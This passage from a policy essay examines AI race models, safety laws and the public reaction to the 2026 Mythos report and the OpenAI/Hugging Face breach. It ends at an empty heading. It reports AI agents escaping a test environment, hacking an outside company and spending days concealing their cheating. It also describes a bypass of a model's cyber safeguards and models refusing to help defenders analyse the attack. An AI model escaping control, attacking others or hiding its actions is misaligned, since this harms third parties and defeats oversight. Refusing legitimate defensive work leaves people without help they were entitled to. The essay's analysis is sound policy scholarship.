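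The 75% full-speed risk is the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan set the strength of the contest to make the companies spend half their computing power on capability, so the model cannot be evidence that companies race this hard. If the full-speed risk is 25%, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If it is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed race.

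Companies might also slow down together without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can pause or race while the level of capability that counts as safe gradually rises. If the hazard beyond that level is low, companies tied at the threshold can't sustain permanent joint restraint. A safeguard that only makes unsafe systems slightly less dangerous could therefore encourage racing, while raising the safe level faster favours restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals did. If they can't clearly see whether a rival has stopped, each tries to outlast the other. Verification tools could help such companies even before a government requires anything.

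### Rules that backfire and rules that help

Not every rule fixes the problem. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) looked at the price of computing power, which a government can raise with taxes or lower with subsidies. In their model, competing companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a company's chance of winning the prize, but a disaster deprives every company of the prize and harms each one further.

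Their safety tax, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. When the competitors are identical, a higher price for computing power makes the outcome safer only if θ exceeds α/β, where α and β measure how well safety and performance, respectively, respond to extra computing power. If both are 0.5, the threshold is 1. With θ at 1.5, doubling the computing power used for both performance and safety lowers a company's odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16%. With θ at 0.5, the same doubling raises those odds by about 19%. A tax on computing power would therefore make a disaster less likely in the first case and more likely in the second.

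Jensen and colleagues also tested whether subsidising the more careful company makes a disaster less likely. A subsidy large enough to leave its rivals hopelessly behind makes a disaster very unlikely, because the winner can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy can backfire by making the rivals cut corners to keep up. When one company is careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidising its less careful rival is often safer. The careful company won't sacrifice much safety to catch up, and the rival, now ahead, has less reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for giving safeguards or cheap computing power to the most responsible developer. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving many numerical cases and did not prove them in general.

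A safety requirement can also fail because it falls on the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) consider a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for a field such as medicine. The builder invests in safety first, the specialist then adds more, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the safety of the final product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

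With equal revenue shares and the simplest cost figures, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the builder, to deliver at least 0.38, which is less than the product's current level. The builder then earns slightly more by adding nothing and leaving the specialist to reach 0.38 alone, so safety falls by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever the two companies share revenue, some weak requirement on the specialist lowers safety in this way.

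If the regulator requires 0.5 from the builder and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. The companies couldn't achieve this by agreement alone, because the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. The law makes that promise credible, so both companies might reasonably ask for it. The California and New York laws bind the builders of large models, not the specialists, so they don't resemble the rule that backfires. The calculation assumes that customers pay for safety and leaves out rival builders and disasters, so it shows how each company can leave safety to the other, but not what happens when builders race.

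Promises backed by penalties could partly replace a general rule. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, simulated companies that copy whichever strategies succeed. Unsafe development was 1.5 times as fast as safe development but could make the winner lose everything. When the chance of that loss was above 78%, companies chose safety anyway. When it was below 33%, the companies as a group did better with unsafe development. Between 33% and 78%, each company preferred unsafe development, although all of them would have done better by being safe.

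Punishing all unsafe development can help in the middle range, but it also suppresses useful risk-taking when the danger is low. Han and colleagues therefore let companies choose whether to promise safe development, and allowed punishment only for those that broke the promise. Companies that promised were safe with one another and cut corners against any that refused, so refusing gave no advantage. This reduced unsafe development in the middle range without suppressing it in the low-risk range, and the regulator did not need to know the true risk. When punishing harmed the punisher as much as the company it punished, some promise-breakers survived. In an earlier paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues found that rewarding safe companies with extra speed also avoided over-regulation in several scenarios.

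AI companies' current commitments usually carry no such penalty. The simulated disaster also hurts only the winner that cut corners. If it could kill people outside the race, the range in which cutting corners is best for everybody would be much smaller and might disappear.

### A race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) studied how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants recruited online and told each to act as a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. A race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player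 who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

Unsafe choices created a risk that the winner would lose everything. This risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player chose the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players had a strong incentive to take it. In a race of nine rounds with the 90% maximum, a single unsafe choice against a rival who always played safe would win the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing it. Each player would earn 59 points if both always played safe, but could expect only about 7 if both always played unsafe.

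Participants often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk was 90%. Those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead, but a rival's behaviour was more consistently linked to participants' choices than their position was. In the fullest analysis, for a player who was level with a rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

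The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being a step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in an analysis that accounted for first-round choices (*p* = 0.048). Without that adjustment, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). For a player who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, being a step behind seems to have been linked to slightly lower odds of an unsafe choice.

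Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to look for these patterns. Before the experiment, they predicted that people would behave differently under a 60% maximum than under a 90% one, and that people's choices would correlate with their general attitude to risk. The data supported neither prediction. Every group faced the same competition, so the experiment does not show how participants would have behaved without a rival.

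The failed prediction about risk is also evidence against the idea that developers use safety gains to go faster. Lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 60% is rather like giving the players a safeguard, and they did not respond with more unsafe choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, showed some sign of making more unsafe choices, but the difference was not significant after the first round. Companies with staff who study such trade-offs may respond more than online volunteers playing for small sums, but nobody has shown that they do.

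### When safeguards help without a law

The forum post lists several ways its argument could fail. For example, safety research might spread at least a little to every company, so that even the worst one is safer than a typical company would have been without it. Some campaigners for AI rules accept much of this point. They expect good technical ideas to spread largely unaided, because inventors want credit and engineers want the best available methods. The post's response is that reckless companies have financial reasons to reject even convincing research. That seems right for costly safeguards but doubtful for cheap ones, especially those that also make products more reliable.

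Customers might also prefer safe products. A business worried about leaked data could buy from the more careful company, whose extra revenue would pay for more computing power. Jensen and colleagues note that the safety tax can disappear when only safe systems sell, and give self-driving cars as an example. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses companies that build products on one supplier's model. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. The forum post's author doubts that the kind of safety businesses pay for has much to do with extinction. For example, a bank that wants its customers' records kept private may not ask whether the model would resist being shut down.

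Investors could favour careful companies because they fear a public failure. The author answers that investors would then be funding more safety work and pressing for stronger rules, but that they don't seem serious about either. Reckless companies might also suffer failures that slow them more than caution slows their rivals, unless a misaligned AI hides its aims until it is too late for a setback.

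Some safeguards cost almost nothing, such as the small detectors that read a model's internal activity. A cautious company can adopt these without falling behind, so it matters much less for the race if a reckless one refuses them. But a company can still use the added safety to go faster. In the worked model, the safeguard was free, and the risk still stayed at 50% until the developer reached its top speed or a legal limit.

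## Do test results and accidents create political will?

Politicians would have to pass any legal limit on the speed of AI development, and the four views disagree about what would move them to do it. People who put their hopes in cheap safeguards expect alarmed officials to choose the cheapest rule. People who build tests expect a credible measurement to be enough, even if nobody has been hurt, and expect officials to base the rule on a test. People who think safeguards reduce the urgency expect accidents to have more effect than tests, but they expect repairs to follow and, if the thermostat model is right, interest to fade. People who think safeguards achieve little without rules expect a frightened company to slow down only for as long as competition allows.

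Two events in 2026 come close to testing these predictions. The first was a test result with no victim, Anthropic's April report on what its new model, Claude Mythos, could do in cybersecurity. The second was an accident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face. By early December they had helped produce an executive order, several bills, a Senate inquiry and a two-week pause in training, but no federal law on AI safety.

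### From Mythos to an unpublished framework

Mythos appeared able to find security flaws throughout the world's software, and Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, such as big technology companies and banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the departing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risk (Newsday, 2026). Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA also voiced grave concerns.

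The Trump administration came into office intending to dismantle AI regulation, and it rescinded a 2023 order by President Biden that made frontier companies share safety-test information with the government. Within weeks of Anthropic's Mythos announcement, it was drafting an order to vet new models before release. The announcement very probably contributed to that change.

The administration weakened the order before Trump signed it. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), the first version would have given the government up to 90 days with certain models before their public release. Trump cancelled the signing, planned for 21 May, because he feared the order would "get in the way" of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version that allows up to 30 days, lets companies decline,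 and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

Mythos had not become any less alarming in those twelve days, but the order had become easier for the companies to comply with. This fits the argument from cost, although compliance became easier because the order required less, as happened with California's SB 53. The order also fits the argument from tests fairly well. It gave agencies until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and this process determines which models the framework covers.

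But people who want tests to support rules usually want outsiders to be able to check the tests, and only officials can check classified ones. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but worried about how much discretion it gives the director of the National Security Agency, who could use it against companies the government is fighting with, such as Anthropic.

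The government soon went well beyond the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version of the same model that Anthropic had released to the public with stronger safeguards. Amazon had found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. The controls forced Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone, including its own employees. Officials lifted them two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help build a shared scale for grading such bypasses. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave only a small group of partners access to its new model, GPT-5.6. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

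*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. After what happened to Anthropic, any company that the government asks to delay a release has reason to treat the request as an order. Officials therefore decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it, without specific authority from Congress.

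Conner could not read the framework either, so he relies on the government's conduct in June and July. The government forced one withdrawal, and a company accepted one delay at its request. These two cases are suggestive, but they don't yet amount to much of a regime. The White House denies that it runs a licensing system. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

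In a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 organisations, ranging from the Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. They warned that a process known only to the largest companies could entrench them at the expense of smaller and open-source developers. Sacks made a similar complaint about Anthropic's bill.

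The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over a Pentagon contract, so the export controls may partly show its willingness to punish Anthropic rather than to regulate AI. The administration's treatment of OpenAI is better evidence of a general policy, because OpenAI had no such dispute with it.

On 4 June a bipartisan group of House members released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would make large developers publish risk frameworks and report safety incidents, with third parties checking their compliance. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. A commission of House Democrats declined to support it as written, and the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, thought it might not do enough to protect innovation. People had expected the bill for months, so Mythos can't have prompted it, but its sponsors used the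 executive order to argue for it, writing that only Congress could make lasting rules.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with their cyber safeguards reduced to show their full ability. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) dates the models' first attempts to leave the test environment to about 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and on 16 July it published an account without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July. On 21 July it announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible.

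*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. People were mostly alarmed by what a similar failure could do inside a hospital or a power grid.

Three days after OpenAI's first announcement, outsiders still did not know how long the agents had run, whether they had worked together or what instructions they had received. OpenAI later published a detailed but heavily redacted report. A team from METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but their work was incomplete and limited in scope, according to *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026).

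No law required OpenAI to disclose any of this. The California and New York laws require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Covino and colleagues think the Illinois law would not have applied either. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that the version the legislature passed would have covered the incident. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the higher threshold in the version the governor signed. If he is right, the changes that made the law acceptable to industry also removed a reporting requirement that would have alerted politicians to future dangers of this kind.

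An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. The day before the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had shut down another internal deployment after a model escaped its closed environment. Mythos had also escaped from a test environment, but a simulated user had told it to try, and it attacked nobody else. The July incident had an outside victim, which went public before OpenAI knew what its models had done.

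### How officials, courts and OpenAI responded

Proposals for new laws came within a day. On 22 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would cover companies with $500 million in AI revenue and models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. These companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. Penalties would run up to $20 million a day. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent testing and international cooperation. ControlAI renewed its call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

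Kahn and Forlini pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face asked for regulation. American models had refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack, because studying an attack looks a lot like preparing one, so the staff had used a Chinese model that they could run on their own servers. Hugging Face's chief executive argued that defenders need open models without such restrictions. An expert at Georgetown University concluded that American policy should support open models, while Robert Trager expected governments to restrict them. The accident therefore gave people a new argument against some safeguards as well as new arguments for rules.

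OpenAI announced its two-week training pause on 18 August. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) described it as a slowdown while the company overhauled its research systems. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) added that OpenAI was moving resources towards safety. Solender and Curi report that the incident led the company to slow the release of its own model.

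The accident was one of two reasons for the pause. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* also mentions the early test results for Astra. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the company would have paused for either reason alone. It released Astra in September, so the delay to that model was short.

The Senate took longer to act. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry on 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and demanded answers to 16 questions by 1 October. He was responding to more than the break-in, citing both OpenAI's report on it and three Anthropic researchers who had said publicly that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade.

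ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes the same week. A researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating competitors than about safety. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, demanded that OpenAI give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill, with Casar as sponsor in the House, that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The accident by itself had led to a bill about switching models off, and Sanders and Casar proposed a slowdown after researchers had spent a week telling people what they feared.

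Three more responses came in three days at the end of September. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for an emergency order against OpenAI. He argued that the company could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

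Uthmeier cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked other organisations' servers and got into government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). But he had other grievances. *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (Bonifacic, 2026) connects the request to a lawsuit from the summer over ChatGPT's alleged link to a mass shooting. The request would slow OpenAI considerably if the court granted it in full, but Florida might have gone to court over the shooting and the harm to minors even without the break-ins.

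A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California the next day, alleging that the break-in violated the state's computer-access law. The group is seeking an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's systems, but no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to appear. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, that roughly 700 helped compromise Hugging Face, and that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating. Hawley proposed making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged senators to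 consider strict liability (liability without proof of fault) where AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

Senators disagreed about China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, thought policymakers were stuck, because slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let autonomous agents operate freely in its economy. Verification tools are supposed to relieve Peters's worry, which is about a rival whose behaviour he cannot check. The hearing had made him more anxious about AI, but it had not made a slowdown easier for him to support.

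### The accident as an advertisement

The law professor Kate Klonick thinks OpenAI's account of the break-in steered politicians towards the wrong laws. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, published on the legal site Lawfare eight days after the announcement, Klonick (2026) observes that OpenAI described models so capable and persistent that they forced their way out, but said much less about the reduced safeguards or the faulty containment. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she writes. OpenAI also gained a user through the remedy, when Hugging Face joined its programme for giving trusted defenders access to its models.

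Klonick objects to what the historian Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype, criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself, so that a warning about the product also works as publicity. She does not accuse OpenAI of staging the incident. Legislators who believe the machine was too powerful to control will want a kill switch, while those who think the company failed to contain it will want mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests, and liability to third parties. Klonick prefers the second set of measures and warns that a poor choice would be hard to undo, as with cookie notices, which websites still show although people know they achieve little.

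Much of this is persuasive. OpenAI disclosed that it had reduced the safeguards, and most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover the internal use of models, where the failure happened. But Klonick's division is too neat in places, since the Kill Switch Act contains a reporting duty as well as a switch. Painter's testimony also counts against the view that the incident showed only an ordinary firm cutting corners, because bad containment explains how the agents got out but not why they spent days concealing what they had done.

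By the end of September officials were mostly treating the incident as a matter of corporate responsibility, as Klonick had wanted. Hawley asked about internal procedures and proposed liability, and the California lawsuit rests on a law about computer access. If OpenAI meant its account as an advertisement, the company also had to deal with a paused training run, a Senate inquiry and two requests for court orders. The account may still have done harm by encouraging people to dismiss warnings as salesmanship. Kahn and Forlini note that many people already suspect AI companies of salesmanship when the companies describe their own models as dangerous.

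### Polls before and after July

Pollsters often ask whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly. This is the closest most polls come to asking about a slowdown, and the question leaves out what people would give up for one. Fox News asked it in January, before either event (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and YouGov (2026) asked it for *The Economist* in May. After the accident, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) described a September poll of voters, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presented one by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

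| Poll | Date in 2026 | People asked | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | Voters | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | Americans | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Reported by Gold | Mid-September | Voters | 50% | – | – |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

These figures give no sign that the accident made more people think AI was moving too fast. The share who thought so fell by seven points from May to late September, but the two polls came from different organisations, with different panels and probably different wording. Even two polls from the same organisation, each with AP-NORC's margin of error, would have to differ by about four points (2.9 × √2) for the gap to mean much. A majority already thought AI was moving too fast in January, before anyone outside Anthropic had heard what Mythos could do.

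Worry about extinction has grown more clearly, at least among liberals. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned that AI will end the human race. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Accidents may not explain this rise, because it took place over three years and concern was already growing. YouGov (2025) found that concern among all Americans rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, when there was no accident like the one at Hugging Face.

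The parties may also be dividing over the speed of AI. In May 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, compared with 76% and 54% in the AP-NORC poll. A difference in method would probably have changed both parties' figures, although the two pollsters may sort independents differently. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap on 18–21 September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If alarm has grown mainly among Democrats, it puts less pressure on a Republican administration than the national totals suggest.

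Some polls that seem to measure a reaction to the accident were conducted before it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024, but it interviewed them on 22–28 June, before the accident. Differences in wording can also make polls seem to conflict. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity, while in a June poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 27% thought extinction by AI likely. Much of that gap comes from the difference between "could" and "likely".

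The June poll also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. According to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), a quarter of voters think humanity could go extinct because of AI but don't rank it as an important issue. Political will depends more on how many voters prioritize AI than on the figures in the table, because a legislator has little to fear from voters who agree that AI is moving too fast but vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries.

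Concern lasted into the autumn. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that in late September about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same of competing with China. Around the same time, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Britain, worry was rising in mid-September, and YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that it persisted in late October, although half the public was using AI every week.

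July's accident does not account for all of this. By mid-September even the heads of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its questions to a series of warnings that week. People's worry in September may have come from what they had heard that month.

People who were alarmed also had no obvious party to turn to. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with it, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. In an earlier CBS News poll, two-thirds doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. People who don't expect regulation to help may not demand a slowdown even if they want one.

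A proper comparison requires asking similar samples the same questions before and after. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has done half of this. For its *AI W38 Topline* (2026), it asked about 1,300 adults in June and July the same core questions it had asked a similar number in February and March. Another round would allow researchers to separate the effect of the summer from the earlier trend, but not the effect of the break-in from that of the September warnings.

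### What two cases can support

No federal law followed either event, which is modest evidence against the idea that a visible danger quickly leads to legislation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under one theory a scare on this scale has a 50% chance of producing a federal law within four months, and under another it has a 10% chance. Someone who began by thinking the theories equally likely, and then saw no law, should lower the probability of the first from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. Congress is also slow to legislate on technology in general, and even narrow bills have failed for years.

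The two cases aren't independent either. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not prompt regulation on its own, but that Mythos had already alarmed American regulators a few months earlier. Without Mythos, the break-in might have drawn less attention. It also happened during a capability test, with the safeguards turned down to get an accurate measurement, so it resulted partly from the testing that others hope will create political will in place of accidents.

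With those cautions, the test result seems to have changed government action more than the accident had by the autumn. Mythos led to an order, a classified benchmark and a forced withdrawal, all from the executive branch, which could act without Congress. The break-in led to bills, letters, a hearing and lawsuits, and to a voluntary White House accord in September that also had other causes. People who hope for accidents may be hoping for the less effective kind of warning. But the difference could also come from the type of threat. National security officials already understood hacking and had powers to deal with it, whereas no office in Washington was responsible for AI models that escape from their developers.

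Technical safeguards did not calm officials as quickly as one would expect if safeguards reduce political urgency. Anthropic had restricted Mythos from the start, but the Treasury secretary still summoned the bankers. When senators wrote to OpenAI in September, a spokesperson said the company had investigated thoroughly and was strengthening its security, but the hearing still went ahead.

In June, officials let Mythos and Fable back onto the market after Anthropic repaired Fable's safeguards. This episode comes closest to safeguards replacing a restriction. Someone worried about crowding out can point out that the restriction lasted two weeks and ended with a technical fix. But Anthropic made that fix under a government order, and officials could lift the order because the flaw was fixable. If Anthropic had been unable to fix it, the government would have had to choose between keeping the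 models off the market indefinitely and releasing them with the flaw that had alarmed officials.

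## Do voluntary safeguards lead to law or take its place?

The summer's alarm also led to the White House accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary commitment by six companies. Some people see such promises as a step towards law, in which companies try a practice out and learn what it costs before legislators make it compulsory for everybody. Others think companies make these promises to avoid a law, and that politicians who would rather not legislate are glad to accept them.

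Since 2023 there has been evidence both that voluntary safeguards lead to law and that they take its place, sometimes in the same document. In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models and share what they learned about risks. The promises were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Biden's order on safety-test reporting that autumn seemed to turn a promise into a rule, but Trump later rescinded it.

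### From company frameworks to statutes

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards Anthropic would need before going further. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. By 2025 METR counted about a dozen companies that had published a framework.

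California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is openly based on developers' voluntary safety frameworks. The legislature found that major developers already publish such frameworks, but that some report too little or too inconsistently. The law therefore requires every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a framework and follow it. The required contents closely resemble those of the voluntary frameworks: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the role of any outside assessors.

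The European Union's Code of Practice, published two months earlier, draws on the same practices but is more demanding. The table compares both with the Seoul promises and the 2026 accord.

| | Seoul promises (2024) | California's SB 53 (2025) | EU Code (2025) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Company sets and publishes them | Company must set and publish them | Company must set them and show them to the AI Office | None |
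| Stopping if the risk is too high | Promised | Not required | Required | None |
| Outside checks | Where appropriate | Company describes whatever it does | Required, with exceptions | Promised |
| Reporting serious incidents | No deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

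California strengthened the company practice. The state's attorney general can now seek a penalty from a developer that ignores its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. State law also protects employees who report dangers. Developers must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, information that few outsiders had seen before.

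The legislature left the promise to stop out of SB 53, which requires a company to explain how it decides whether to release a model but never forbids the release. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. They removed the ban and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, that is shorter than California's, and created a state office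 to oversee the developers.

So legislators in both states wrote into law the parts of the frameworks that companies found easiest, and dropped the part that could one day make a company give up a product. We would expect this if the argument from cost is right. Someone suspicious of voluntary frameworks would expect it too, since the companies had written the options from which the legislators chose.

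The frameworks probably made SB 53 easier to write and pass. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, arguing in part that it formalised what leading companies were already doing. But nobody can know what California would have done without the frameworks. It might have passed nothing, or it might have passed a much harsher law after the Hugging Face incident.

Europe is harder for the sceptics to explain, because the promise to stop survived there. One difference is that the experts who drafted the Code were filling in the details of an existing law, the AI Act, whose duties applied to the big developers whether or not they signed the Code. Legislators in California and New York were still trying to get their governors to approve a new law.

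### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic became the first company to commit to pause training more capable models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. It weakened this promise in February 2026, when it published a third version of its policy without the unilateral commitment.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds had not persuaded others of the danger as Anthropic had hoped. The political climate had turned against regulation, with governments putting competitiveness first. And it did not believe any one company could meet the requirements for the most capable models, such as security good enough to keep out the best-resourced governments.

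It also argued more generally that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is close to the forum post's argument that safeguards harm the companies that adopt them. Gan's model gives it some support, since a company in the model that restrained itself alone achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

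The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and some of these reports go to outside reviewers. It would still consider delaying a model if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

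Anthropic also wrote that it had hoped policies like its original one would become industry standards or inform laws, and it counted the California, New York and EU rules as a partial success. By its own account, then, the policy was always meant partly as a draft for wider rules, but Anthropic withdrew the policy's most demanding clause before any American legislature had adopted it.

The withdrawal also shows a limit of copying companies' frameworks into law. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic changed its policy. The law requires a company to follow its current published framework, but the company can rewrite that framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The public learned what Anthropic had dropped and why, but California could not make the company keep its promise.

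Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine he worried that replacing clear thresholds with a more gradual approach could let danger grow slowly, without any single moment that sets off an alarm. This concern applies to legislators too. A senator can hold a hearing when a company publicly crosses a threshold, but a slightly worse quarterly report is unlikely to prompt one.

Anthropic's reversal could make other companies warier of ambitious voluntary commitments. A developer that promises to pause and later withdraws the promise invites criticism it could have avoided by never making one. But a promise that companies could drop without embarrassment would be worth even less to the public, or to a legislator who wanted to copy it.

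### The White House accord

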